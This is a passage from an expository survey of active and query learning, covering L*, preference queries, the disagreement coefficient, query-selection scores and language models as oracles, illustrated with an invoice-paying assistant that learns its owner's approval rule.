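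Random testing takes less effort but can miss nearly all wrong rules. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) tested rules from a learner that sometimes stopped too early. When any sequence of events was possible, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong rules. In simulated environments such as a taxi service and an office, where the tests were random runs of an agent, 60 tests exposed only three of 135 wrong rules and 300 tests exposed 21. The undetected wrong rules differed from the right ones on at most 0.2% of random runs, but an agent that acts with a purpose may encounter such cases far more often.

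Mascherbauer and Aichernig programmed L* in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and proved its guarantees for the program itself. If the membership answers fit some automaton and every counterexample is genuine, L* always stops, and its result never has more states than the rule needs. For the result to be correct, the oracle must also never accept a wrong conjecture. If a test misses an error and the oracle accepts the conjecture, the learned rule is therefore too simple.

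A conjecture that is too simple can be too strict or too permissive. "Never send" would only be a nuisance, but suppose the owner's rule is "send nothing more after a complaint." She accepts the empty sequence, "complaint" and "send", so the first conjecture has a single state and allows every sequence. If nobody thinks of the sequence "complaint, send", the assistant ends up with no restriction.

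### When the oracle is a person

Software will run any sequence, but the owner will have less patience with odd ones. Six of the 21 questions in the worked run are about what may follow an unreviewed send. For example, "send, review, send" is outside the concept because its first action broke the rule. The owner might well answer "inside", thinking of the second letter, which someone did review. The row for "send, review" would then be "no, yes", a pattern that no other row has, and L* would create a state for it. To avoid this, the designer has to tell her whether she is judging the whole history or only the last action.

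It is better to avoid asking such questions. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) adapts L# to systems in which an error is final, so the learner stops exploring a sequence once an error occurs. Knowing that errors are final would also reduce the 16 questions of the Rivest and Schapire version to ten. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) studies learners that receive other facts about the rule in advance. If the assistant knows that doing the same thing twice in a row never matters, it doesn't have to ask about "review, review" or two sends in a row. That leaves seven questions, all easy for the owner to judge: the empty sequence, the three single actions, "review, edit", "edit, send" and "review, edit, send".

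She may also have no opinion about some sequences. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) gives a method for finding the smallest automaton that accepts every sequence in one set and rejects every sequence in another, and that may accept or reject the rest. This freedom can make the automaton smaller, but it's an open problem whether a learner can always find the smallest one with polynomially many questions of this kind.

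Finding a counterexample to an automaton is harder for a user than labelling an unusual sequence, so Roy and Huang drop equivalence queries. Their learner keeps a version space of formulas up to a certain size, written in a logic for describing finite sequences. It compares its current best formula with one rival at a time, computes a sequence that the two label differently, and has the user label it. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas. If no sequence separates them, they are equivalent, and the learner discards the rival without asking the user.

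The learner found the right rule for all 36 test targets when it compared every rival rule. Counting an initial sample of ten, it needed 16.2 labels on average for unrestricted sequences and 12.5 when it asked only about sequences that could occur in the environment. The learner had to know the size of the right formula to within one symbol, and it sometimes had to store millions of candidates. A program played the user and never gave a wrong label, so these results don't yet show how well the learner would do with people.

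Roy and Huang also let the user give hints in ordinary language. In one example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user says that a delivery is missing after a pickup, and the learner then needs 16 labels instead of 20 to find the rule. The benefit depends on how the learner uses the hint. If it searches first among rules that fit the hint, and tries others only when none of those fits the labels, correct hints reduce the number of questions by up to 16%, but wrong hints lower the success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%. If the learner uses hints only to decide which competing rules to compare first, wrong hints do no harm, but correct ones save almost no questions.

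### Comparing two sequences

A person may find it easier to say which of two sequences is better than to say whether one is acceptable. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people's comparisons were more accurate than their labels, though less informative. To learn from comparisons, it assumes that a person never prefers a sequence outside the concept to one inside it. If the owner prefers "review, send" to "send", the learner can eliminate every rule that allows "send" but not "review, send". It can't eliminate "never send" from this comparison, because that rule rejects both sequences.

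They tested a mixture of the two kinds of question on a robot that must dry itself after crossing water and before recharging. A program again played the user and also supplied counterexamples. L* needed 11 membership queries and two equivalence queries. The mixed method could use fewer than 11 membership queries, but each one it avoided required about two extra comparisons. It is therefore worth using if a comparison takes the user less than half the effort of a label. It can also detect some mistakes, since a user who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must have made one.

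Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replace membership queries with queries that ask the user to compare two sequences. Their algorithm, REMAP, fills the observation table with unknowns instead of "yes" and "no". If the user rates two sequences as equally good, REMAP gives them the same unknown. Otherwise, it records which unknown is greater. Once the table is closed and consistent, a constraint solver finds values for the unknowns that satisfy these relations. The learned automaton can sort sequences into more than two classes, such as safe, risky and dangerous.

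REMAP has the same kind of guarantee as L* but requires more discipline from the user. The owner would have to call "review, send" and "review, send, send" equally good because both are acceptable, even if the duplicate letter annoys her. Shah and colleagues let her prefer one acceptable sequence to another. The exact form of REMAP also still needs counterexamples, each with its correct class.

### Language models as teachers

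A language model that has read the owner's instructions could answer most of the questions for her. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, tried this with the drying robot and Mixtral-8x7B. When they asked the model to write the whole automaton, the result looked almost random. It did better with single membership queries. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) catalogues the mistakes that newer models still make when they build automata directly. One model got the required ending of a pattern right but mishandled the part that may repeat.

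Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues let the model answer "unsure" as well as "yes" and "no", because it had often guessed after writing in its reasoning that it didn't know. This clearly improved the results. The learner used two demonstrations of the task to fill the gaps left by "unsure" answers. In some runs the instructions left out the drying rule, but the demonstrations implied it, since the robot detoured to dry off after slipping into water.

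They also compared L* with a learner that queries only sequences on which two small candidate automata disagree. The second learner did as well or better throughout. L* makes many queries just to complete its table, and each one risks another made-up answer from the model. They tested only one task, but the same reasoning applies to a person who sometimes answers carelessly.

A 2024 study by Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez allowed for wrong answers with a *probabilistic minimally adequate teacher*, in which a language model answers membership queries and is sometimes wrong, but the counterexamples are always right. The errors are persistent, so repeating a query brings the same wrong answer. The study used 28 automata from textbook exercises, and the model received a description of each rule with one accepted and one rejected example.

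With plain yes/no prompts, 15.6% of the model's answers were wrong. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6.8%. Adding a second check of the reasoning reduced it to 4.4%, and showing the model similar sequences with known labels reduced it to 4.7%. TTT still learned only 57% of the automata correctly with the best prompt. It needed about 13 answers from the model per automaton, and if each answer has an independent 4.7% chance of being wrong, all 13 are correct only slightly more than half the time. One wrong answer is enough to spoil the result, because a correct counterexample will eventually contradict it and the learner cannot determine which answer to discard.

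An older method, LearnAnyway, overwrites a wrong answer when a counterexample shows the correct label for the same sequence. This is slow when the counterexamples are long, because they rarely match the sequences the model got wrong. Chen and colleagues added a second learner, which runs when the answers conflict. It fits an automaton to a sample of the stored answers and counterexamples, relabels the stored answers to match, and returns them to the first learner. This method learned all the automata, compared with 83% for LearnAnyway. It was the most efficient choice until about 18% of the answers were wrong. Beyond that, ignoring the model and learning from counterexamples alone took fewer questions.

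All of this relied on correct counterexamples, which came from comparing each conjecture with the known target. Later work had to find counterexamples another way. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) uses a small language model to answer the membership queries for an automaton that sorts prompts by type, and tests each conjecture on a set of prompts with known labels. The finished automaton sorts a new prompt in under 0.05 milliseconds without calling the model.

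The same three researchers extended this work in *CEDAR*, an agent that plays Minecraft (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026). GPT-5.5 answers the membership queries, and the game supplies counterexamples when a plan fails. CEDAR learns one automaton for a skill, such as mining diamonds, and another for a restriction, such as sleeping at night. It then combines them into an automaton that accepts only the sequences that both accept, so the restriction applies at every step. In all five trials, CEDAR found diamonds and kept to the restriction. Two agents that write their own code never did both in the same trial, even when a programmed check prompted them to sleep.

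The combined automaton enforces the restriction that CEDAR learned, which may differ from the one the user meant. The game can show whether the agent found a diamond, but not whether the user would have approved of how the agent found it. For restrictions, CEDAR can therefore also take counterexamples from a person.

CEDAR can also miss a restriction because it chooses the actions and events for each task from a list of 1,429 and can't learn a rule about anything missing from that list. The invoice assistant missed the problem with the whisky for the same reason.

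## Choosing the next case to ask about

The owner rarely needs her assistant to learn her exact rule. If she accepts one wrong decision in 100, the assistant needs fewer answers, and how many fewer depends on how well it chooses its questions. Theorists measure how much choosing the questions helps by comparing active learning with *passive* learning, in which the owner labels cases picked at random.

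### Nine labels instead of 369

Suppose again that she cares only about the amount, but her limit can now be any sum, down to the cent. The assistant collects random invoices, and she labels them all. Any limit between the largest amount she accepts and the smallest she refuses fits her answers. To keep the error rate below ε, the sample must contain one invoice below her limit and one above it, each close enough that less than a share ε of all invoices lies between it and the limit. With ε = 1%, a sample of 369 invoices has a 95% chance of containing both.

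Now suppose the assistant sorts the same 369 invoices by amount before asking anything. The owner's labels must run "inside" up to some point and "outside" from there on. The change could be in any of 370 places, and a binary search finds it with nine questions. Those nine answers determine the other 360 labels. With ε = 0.1%, she would have to label about 3,700 random invoices or answer 12 chosen questions. In *Coarse Sample Complexity Bounds for Active Learning*, Dasgupta (2005) uses this kind of rule to show that active learning can cut the number of labels from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). The assistant still has to collect just as many invoices, but that takes none of the owner's time.

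### When the saving disappears

With a slightly richer class of rules, choosing the questions may no longer reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the owner accepts only invoices in one band of amounts, such as the usual price range of a particular service. If the invoices are divided by amount into about 100 bands, each holding just over 1% of them, her band could be any of these, and an assistant that misses it will misjudge more than the tolerated 1% of invoices. As with the single accepted combination of facts, each "no" rules out only one candidate. In general, the assistant needs about 1/ε labels however it chooses its questions, as many as a passive learner.

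Dasgupta first makes the argument with points on a circle and a straight line that may cut off a small slice of it. He then shows that larger regions in the same class are easy to learn. If the owner's band covers 20% of invoices, random questions turn up an accepted one after five tries on average, and a binary search then finds each edge. The number of questions needed to learn a band therefore ranges from about log(1/ε) to about 1/ε, depending on which band the owner wants. A designer who knows only the class of rules can't predict how many questions the owner will face, unless the owner supplies an accepted invoice at the start.

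A few rare cases can also restore the saving in labels. Dasgupta adds a tiny proportion of other points to his circle, placed so that every possible boundary divides them evenly. The learner finds the boundary among these points by binary search and can then work out where on the circle to look for the slice. But if the helpful points make up one case in a million, the learner has to inspect about a million unlabelled cases to find one. An assistant that can invent cases doesn't need to search for them. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, constructs problems in which a learner needs about 1/ε labels if it can ask only about real cases, but about log(1/ε) if it can invent them.

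### The disagreement coefficient

The cases on which at least two surviving rules differ form the *disagreement region*, which Settles called the region of uncertainty. In a simple method that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed, the assistant goes through invoices in random order and asks about one only if it lies in this region.

This method saves many labels only if the region shrinks quickly as the surviving rules get closer to the right one. Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, measures this with the *disagreement coefficient*, θ. Take the right rule *h* and gather all the rules in the class that differ from it on at most a share *r* of cases. Let D(*r*) be the share of cases on which any two of these rules disagree. Then

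θ = the largest value of D(*r*) / *r* over all *r* > 0.

If amounts are spread evenly and measured as shares of all invoices, the rules within *r* of the right spending limit set it at most *r* too low or too high. They disagree on a stretch of 2*r*, so θ is 2. A band has two edges that can each move in two directions, so θ is 4 when the band is wide. When the band is narrow, a tiny band anywhere else is also close to it, because both rules refuse nearly every invoice. The disagreement region is then the whole range of amounts. For a band that covers a share *w* of invoices, θ is therefore the larger of 4 and 1/*w*, which is 4 for a band covering 40% of invoices and 50 for one covering 2%.

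If the owner's answers fit some rule in the class perfectly, the method of Cohn and colleagues needs about θ × *d* × log(1/ε) labels, leaving out smaller factors. Here *d* is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for limits and 2 for bands. Hanneke proves the bound by showing that the disagreement region keeps halving:

1. Let P be the share of all cases that lie in the region. The assistant asks about random cases from it until every surviving rule is wrong on at most 1/(2θ) of the region. This takes roughly θ × *d* labels.
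2. Outside the region, all the survivors agree with the right rule. Each is therefore wrong on at most P/(2θ) of all cases.
3. By the definition of θ, rules this close to the right one disagree on at most θ × P/(2θ) = P/2 of all cases.

After about log₂(1/ε) rounds the region holds less than a share ε of cases, and any surviving rule is good enough.

The coefficient depends on both the rules and which cases occur. When flat boundaries pass through the centre of a sphere and cases are spread evenly over its surface, the coefficient grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Sharma shows that it can rise to about 1/ε for flat boundaries in three or more dimensions when extreme cases are common enough.

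### When no rule fits perfectly

The owner may answer inconsistently, or want something that no rule in the class describes. In either case, one answer that contradicts the best available rule would eliminate it. The A² algorithm (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) discards a rule only once the answers show with statistical confidence that another is better. It never does much worse than passive learning, but for a long time researchers could prove a clear advantage only in favourable cases. *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) describes the prevailing view that, without assumptions about the labels, active learning cannot in general do much better than passive learning.

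*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that, for every class of rules, the main term in the number of labels is smaller for active learning than for passive learning. The active term is the passive one multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best rule. If the best rule is wrong about 5% of invoices, the main term shrinks to on the order of a twentieth. If it is wrong about 30%, the saving is modest. Earlier general bounds multiplied the main term by θ or something similar, so they guaranteed no saving for a narrow band. The new method adaptively isolates regions of high variance, and *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) adapts this strategy to passive learning.

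Finding Dasgupta's narrow bands still takes many questions. When some rule fits perfectly, the best error rate is zero and the theorem's main term vanishes, so the number of questions needed to find the band depends entirely on the smaller terms. The theorem compares rates of growth and leaves out constants, so a designer can't use it to work out how many questions a particular owner will have to answer.

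### Three ways to score a case

The method of Cohn and colleagues treats all cases in the disagreement region alike. In practice, a learner usually gives each candidate case a score and asks about the highest-scoring one. The three best-known scoring methods can each rank a different case first.

Suppose the assistant keeps four models of the owner, all equally plausible so far, and there are three invoices it could ask her about next. She is not perfectly consistent, so each model gives a probability that she will answer "inside" for each invoice.

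| Invoice | Probability of "inside" under each model | Uncertainty | Committee | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill | 52%, 52%, 52%, 52% | **0.999** | 0 | 0 |
| Repair by a new supplier | 70%, 70%, 45%, 45% | 0.984 | **1** | 0.047 |
| Software renewal | 95%, 95%, 95%, 5% | 0.849 | 0.811 | **0.562** |

All three scores use *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no question with probability *p* of "yes", it is

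H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the answer is certain.

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the case whose answer is hardest to predict. It scores each case by H(*p*), where *p* is the average of the models' probabilities. The restaurant bill scores highest because its average, 52%, is almost an even chance.

In *query by committee*, each model votes for the label to which it assigns the higher probability. If *v* is the share of votes for "inside", the case's score is H(*v*). All the models vote the same way on the restaurant bill, so it scores 0. They split two to two on the repair, which scores highest and is asked about next. Dasgupta, Kalai and Monteleoni (2009) call a 1997 analysis of this method by Freund and colleagues an early dramatic demonstration of what active learning could do. In that analysis, the cases are spread evenly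 over a sphere and the boundary is flat and passes through its centre. The number of labels needed then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer would reduce the uncertainty about which model is right:

EIG = H(models) − [P(inside) × H(models after "inside") + P(outside) × H(models after "outside")].

The entropy of a set of models with weights *w* is the sum of −*w* log₂ *w*, so four equally plausible models start with 2 bits. For the software renewal, the average probability of "inside" is 72.5%. If the owner accepts it, the fourth model's weight falls from 25% to under 2% and the entropy falls to 1.68 bits. If she refuses, the fourth model's weight rises to 86% and the entropy falls to 0.79 bits. The expected entropy afterwards is 0.725 × 1.68 + 0.275 × 0.79 = 1.44 bits, so the expected gain is 0.56 bits. Asking about the repair gains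 only 0.05 bits, because models that assign it 70% and 45% are both compatible with either answer. Asking about the restaurant bill gains nothing, because all the models make the same prediction.

If the candidates are equally plausible strict rules, which give only probabilities of 0 or 1, the three scores are identical. They all select the case that splits the rules most evenly, as the $650 invoice did. The choice of score matters once the learner allows for answers that vary.

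### Odd cases and near-copies

Uncertainty sampling can keep choosing restaurant bills. If the owner accepts about half of such bills, further labels leave the probability near 50%, so the next restaurant bill again ranks as the most uncertain case. Query by committee avoids this problem, but it counts a model's 51% prediction as a full vote, so it may choose a case on which its members barely differ. It also needs members that make different mistakes, since four models that all get a case wrong in the same way will agree about it.

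An unusual invoice can mislead all three. For example, the firm might once have received a bill in a foreign currency for storing a boat. The models were trained on nothing like it, so their predictions may be random and differ widely. Her answer would then help distinguish between the models, but it might not improve any decision about the invoices that arrive every week. Information gain measures how much an answer reveals about the models, whether or not the differences between them ever affect a decision.

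In his survey, Settles describes one remedy, multiplying a case's score by its average similarity to the others in the pool. If the boat bill scores 1 and has an average similarity of 0.1, its weighted score is 0.1. A repair bill with a score of 0.98 and an average similarity of 0.6 has a weighted score of 0.59, so the assistant asks about it first. The drawback is that the assistant then puts off asking about rare cases, including any in which a wrong payment would be costly.

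When the assistant sends the owner several questions at once, near-copies can make some of them redundant. If the software renewal arrives every month, each copy scores 0.562 before she has answered anything. After she answers one, a second copy adds only 0.15 bits on average, even if the models treat her two answers as independent. A batch of the five highest scores could therefore be the same question five times. To prevent this, the assistant can group similar invoices and take the best from each group, or rescore the rest of the pool as if it already had the first answer.

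It can also reserve some questions for random invoices. Dasgupta's method for wide bands starts with random questions because the learner must see a case on each side of an edge before it can search for that edge. Random questions also include invoices that the models confidently agree about, which none of the three scores would select.

### When a language model proposes the rules

So far the assistant has had its candidate rules or models from the start. A language model can instead write new candidates as the answers come in. In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) found that the most informative question isn't always the best one for a learner that works this way.

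The study used the Number Game, in which the learner has to work out a hidden rule about the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated candidate rules as short Python programs, and the learner discarded any that did not run or did not fit the answers so far. It gave more weight to programs that a code model scored as simple and likely, and to those that covered fewer numbers. Each new answer eliminated the programs that contradicted it, and when too few remained, the learner had Gemini generate more.

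Chari and Pattanaik compared three ways of choosing the next number to ask about. The first picked the number with the highest expected information gain. The second, the *positive test strategy*, picked a random number that fit the leading rule, much as people often test a hunch by looking for examples that fit it. The third picked any number at random. Each run was limited to 50 questions, and the table shows how many the learner needed.

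| Hidden rule | Random | Expected positives | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | Over 50 | 8 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Last digit is 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Digits sum to less than 8 | Over 50 | Over 50 | 43 |
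| Remainder 5 when divided by 9 | 41 | Over 50 | 31 |
| One less than a prime | Over 50 | Over 50 | Over 50 |
| Twice a square minus 2 | Over 50 | Over 50 | Over 50 |

Asking about expected positives beat information gain on the four easy rules and lost on all the others that either strategy solved. It failed on "multiples of 3 or 7" because, when the leading rule is "multiples of 3", every number that fits the leading rule also fits the true one. The learner hears "yes" each time and has no reason to try 7 or 14. Information gain favours numbers on which the candidate rules disagree, so it can expose a rule that is too narrow.

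Chari and Pattanaik explain the results on easy rules by what happens after an informative answer. The answer to a question near the boundary eliminates many programs at once, and the language model has to replace them. The new programs must fit an awkward collection of edge cases, and the model tends to propose ones that are invalid, inconsistent or too specific. The formula for information gain doesn't account for this, because it covers only the programs already on the list. Questions about expected positives produce data that the model can more easily fit with sensible programs.

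One of the paper's example runs shows how the learner can go wrong. The hidden rule was "multiples of 4", and the information-gain learner started with the right rule and asked about 64 and then 32. Both were inside the concept, but both are also powers of 2, and the learner switched to "power of 2" with a confidence of 1.00. It kept the wrong rule through two more questions and dropped it only when it learned that 36 was inside too. The preference for narrow rules probably contributed. Seven of the numbers are powers of 2 and 26 are multiples of 4, so by the learner's formula two accepted numbers favour "power of 2" by a factor of almost 14. That extra weight makes sense when a teacher picks examples from inside the concept, but here the learner had picked the numbers itself.

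The results for random questions support only half of the explanation. Random questions beat information gain on all four easy rules, which fits the idea that boundary questions make the language model's task harder. But they also did at least as well as expected positives on every rule in the table, even though they weren't chosen to keep the data easy. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer expected positives to random cases. The table has only one count for each combination, so a difference of one or two questions may be due to chance.

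Chari and Pattanaik suggest starting with expected positives and switching to information gain when progress stalls or the rule seems to have several parts, though they did not test this. No strategy found the last two rules, because choosing better questions can't help if the language model almost never proposes the right rule. A learner can also be highly confident in a wrong rule. They count a run as finished when the leading rule reaches 95% confidence, and by that test alone the learner in the example would have stopped at "power of 2". An invoice assistant with the same stopping rule would start paying bills based on a rule that was only the best of those it had considered.

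### Choosing which answers people compare

Developers face the same choice on a much larger scale when they train language models on human preferences. They ask people to compare two responses to a prompt, and train a *reward model* to predict which response people will prefer. The usual formula gives the probability that response A beats response B as 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is A's predicted score minus B's.

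In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents for simulated robots and Atari games from people's comparisons of short clips. To choose the comparisons, they trained several reward models and asked about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most, a form of query by committee. They called this a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random choice in some tasks. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) credit Mehta and colleagues with formalizing active selection for language models in 2023. Many later methods borrowed from the statistical design of experiments and chose comparisons that would reduce the overall uncertainty about the scores.

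Zhao and Jun argue that asking about the pair with the widest confidence interval wastes labels. Suppose the interval for the difference in score between two responses is 1 to 5 for one pair and −0.5 to 1 for another. The first interval is wider, but it is entirely positive, so it already shows which response people prefer. The second includes zero, so people could prefer either response. Their methods ask about pairs like the second until the interval no longer includes zero. On real and artificial preference data, these methods needed fewer labels than earlier ones to reach the same quality.

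Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion for a different purpose. They had 30 language models answer each prompt, used a set of reward models to select two answers, and had another language model judge which was better. They then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on the judgments. The table shows how much each selection method improved this model on average over four benchmarks, and how much the same data improved a separate reward model.

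| Pairs selected | Gain of the fine-tuned model | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One sampled as best, one as worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The most uncertain comparisons were worse than random ones for fine-tuning. They were slightly better for the reward model, but by less than the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as a meaningful difference. Pairs with a large expected gap in quality were best for both. A model fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than one fine-tuned on 60,000 random pairs, probably because a model learns more about how to write from a good answer next to a poor one than from two answers of similar quality.

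DeltaQwen shows how a lack of diversity can hurt training. It needs no labels because it always compares answers from the same two models and treats the larger model's answer as better. It produced the best fine-tuned model, but its pairs were too similar for a reward model to learn much about other answers, and random pairs were far better for training one. Its lead in fine-tuning also disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues changed the training algorithm.

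The invoice assistant is closer to the problem that Zhao and Jun studied, because it has to predict which side of a boundary a case falls on. Pairs with a large gap would mostly consist of an invoice the owner plainly accepts and one she plainly refuses. But a person is also most likely to waver on the near-ties that Zhao and Jun recommend. Zhao and Jun's model treats this wavering as independent random noise that more labels can average out.

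Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, tested selection over several rounds of labelling and training on reasoning problems. On grade-school mathematics, one model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.6% after four rounds with random pairs. It rose to 36.6% with pairs chosen by entropy, 37.3% with pairs chosen by how certain the model was of its preference, and 39.4% with both measures combined. On competition mathematics, the same model started at 4.6% and reached 11.4% after one round with random pairs, slightly higher than with any of the other three methods.

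Their own method is also designed to catch mistakes that an uncertainty score would miss. The model answers each problem several times. If its answers vary, the problem is a candidate for labelling. If they mostly agree, the method usually takes the majority answer as the label. It still sends some of these problems to the oracle, choosing those least like the problems already verified. This brought accuracy on the grade-school problems to 43.6%, although an unknown part of the gain came from the majority-answer labels. On the competition problems, accuracy reached only 8.5% in the first round, lower than with random choice.

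## Using real cases or inventing new ones

Uncertainty, committee votes and information gain are all ways to rank existing cases. If the remaining rules differ mainly on large invoices from new suppliers, and the firm received none last year, asking about even the highest-scoring invoice in the pool will eliminate few rules. The assistant could instead invent an invoice that splits the rules evenly and ask the owner about it.

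*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the advantage of inventing cases with the trolley problem. A train is heading towards some people, and the user can divert it onto another track. One user wants to harm as few people as possible, and another thinks it wrong to steer a train into anyone. They agree whenever either track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group, so a learner that sees only such cases can't tell which kind of user it has. To find out, it has to ask about a train heading for the larger group with someone on the other track, even if no such case has ever come up.

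### Halfway between a 5 and a 7

One of the first serious attempts to ask people about invented cases failed. It used an algorithm by Baum for training small neural networks, in which each *hidden unit* divides the possible inputs with a flat boundary. The output depends on which side of each boundary an input falls.

The algorithm in Baum and Lang's *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* finds one of these boundaries by starting with a case from inside the concept and one from outside, so at least one boundary must lie between them. It locates a point on the boundary by binary search, querying the midpoint each time and keeping the half whose ends have different labels. It then finds more points on the same boundary until it has as many as there are inputs, and solves a set of equations for the boundary's position. Repeating this with other pairs of cases reveals other hidden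 units.

The query algorithm worked very well when a program answered its questions. Baum and Lang generated random networks with up to 200 hidden units and tried to reproduce them. On networks with 30 or 50 hidden units, ordinary training ran for 150 hours and still got 10% of its own training data wrong. The query algorithm reached 99% accuracy on the same networks in an hour and a half, and at least 98% on networks with 200 hidden units.

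Lang and Baum then applied the algorithm to handwritten digits, with people answering its queries, and reported in 1992 that the attempt had failed. The algorithm worked on pixels, so its midpoint between a 5 and a 7 was the average of the two images, with both digits on top of each other at half strength. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, attribute the failure to the images, many of which contained no recognisable character. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, instead emphasise that people labelled blurs between a 5 and a 7 very inconsistently. They consider such inconsistency normal near the boundary of any concept. Better images would solve the problem if Freund and colleagues are right, but some of it would remain if Angluin and colleagues are right.

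A binary search also handles inconsistent answers badly. If someone wrongly calls the first midpoint a 5, the algorithm keeps the half that does not contain the boundary. Even if every later answer is correct, the search then converges on that first midpoint.

The invoice assistant would have the same trouble if it mixed the facts of an accepted invoice with those of a refused one to find one that matters among 1,000. If it copied half the facts of a hotel bill into a plumber's bill, it might ask the owner whether it may pay a plumber's bill that charges for two nights and breakfast.

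### Three ways an invented case can fail

The owner can't label the pipe repair with breakfast, because it doesn't describe anything. Most combinations of fine-grained features are like this. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) gives the example of sorting black-and-white pictures of flowers by species. A picture of only 16 by 16 pixels has 2²⁵⁶ possible versions, about 10⁷⁷, and almost none of them show a flower. Text has a further problem, because a learner may represent it as a list of word frequencies, and there may be no sentence that matches the list it has invented.

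Other invented cases make sense but cannot occur. Suppose the assistant asks about a $650 electricity bill that matches a purchase order, and the firm never raises purchase orders for electricity. The owner understands the question, but her answer will not help with any real invoice. She might even refuse the bill because an order for electricity looks like fraud, and the assistant would wrongly conclude that her limit is below $650.

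A learner can also waste questions on possible cases if it ignores how often they occur. Freund and colleagues show this with a concept that has two separate limits. Suppose the owner has one limit for goods and another for services, and her invoices are split evenly between the two. A question about the middle of either remaining range eliminates half of the possible pairs of limits, so it gains exactly one bit. An assistant that asked only about goods would gain a bit every time, but its error rate on services would never improve. Freund and colleagues avoid this with a committee of two. They draw real cases at random and ask about a case only if two rules, picked at random from those that fit the answers so far, disagree about it. Once the range for goods is narrow, two such rules seldom disagree about goods, so most of the questions concern services.

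An invented case can also be realistic and still unclear, like the plumber's invoice for the burst pipe. Making it more realistic would not make it clearer. Angluin and colleagues let the oracle answer "I don't know" to such a case, and they accept a final rule whichever way it labels the case.

### When an experiment gives the answer

King and colleagues' robot scientist invents its own questions but avoids these problems, because no person has to answer them. It investigates which yeast genes encode which enzymes, and each of its hypotheses assigns a gene to an enzyme. Each question is an experiment in which the robot tries to grow yeast under chosen conditions, and the result is labelled "growth" or "no growth". According to *Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*, the robot picks the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses.

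An odd experiment still has a definite result. Once the robot has prepared a strange mixture of nutrients, the case is real, and yeast either grows in it or doesn't. There is no similar fact about whether an image of a 5 on top of a 7 is a 5, because an image is a 5 only if people read it as one.

A robot can also answer far more questions than a person. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* reports that the first prototype, Adam, began work at the end of 2005 and has since made new discoveries about yeast. Adam can start about 1,000 experiments a day, according to *Representation of research hypotheses*.

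Since some experiments use more expensive materials than others, King and colleagues minimised the expected cost rather than the number of experiments. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* gives their formula, in which the expected cost of settling a question is the price of the next experiment plus the expected cost of the experiments still needed after it. The best next experiment minimises this total. Suppose exactly one of four genes encodes an enzyme, and each is equally likely to be the one. An experiment that splits them into two pairs costs $40, and one that tests a single gene costs $10. Starting with the even split costs $50 in all, while testing one gene at a time costs $22.50 on average, although it may take three experiments instead of two.

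*Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* tested a newer system on synthetic data from a model of a whole metabolism, after hiding some of the known gene functions. By choosing which experiments to run, the system recovered the hidden functions at a tenth of the cost of randomly chosen experiments.

### Staying close to real cases

If a person has to answer, the simplest precaution is to ask about a real case with only a few details changed, which is called a *local membership query*. *Textual Membership Queries* applies this to language by modifying labeled texts. The assistant could take a $250 invoice that the owner accepted last week and ask whether she would still accept it without the purchase order. She can easily imagine that invoice, and if she refuses it, the assistant knows that the missing purchase order is the reason.

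But small changes can add up. When the assistant learned a rule with alternatives, it also began with a real invoice, but it kept every change the owner accepted before trying the next. With 50 facts on record, the last questions could be about an invoice unlike any she has received. A limit on the total number of changes prevents this, but it also keeps the assistant from asking about kinds of invoices for which it has no real cases.

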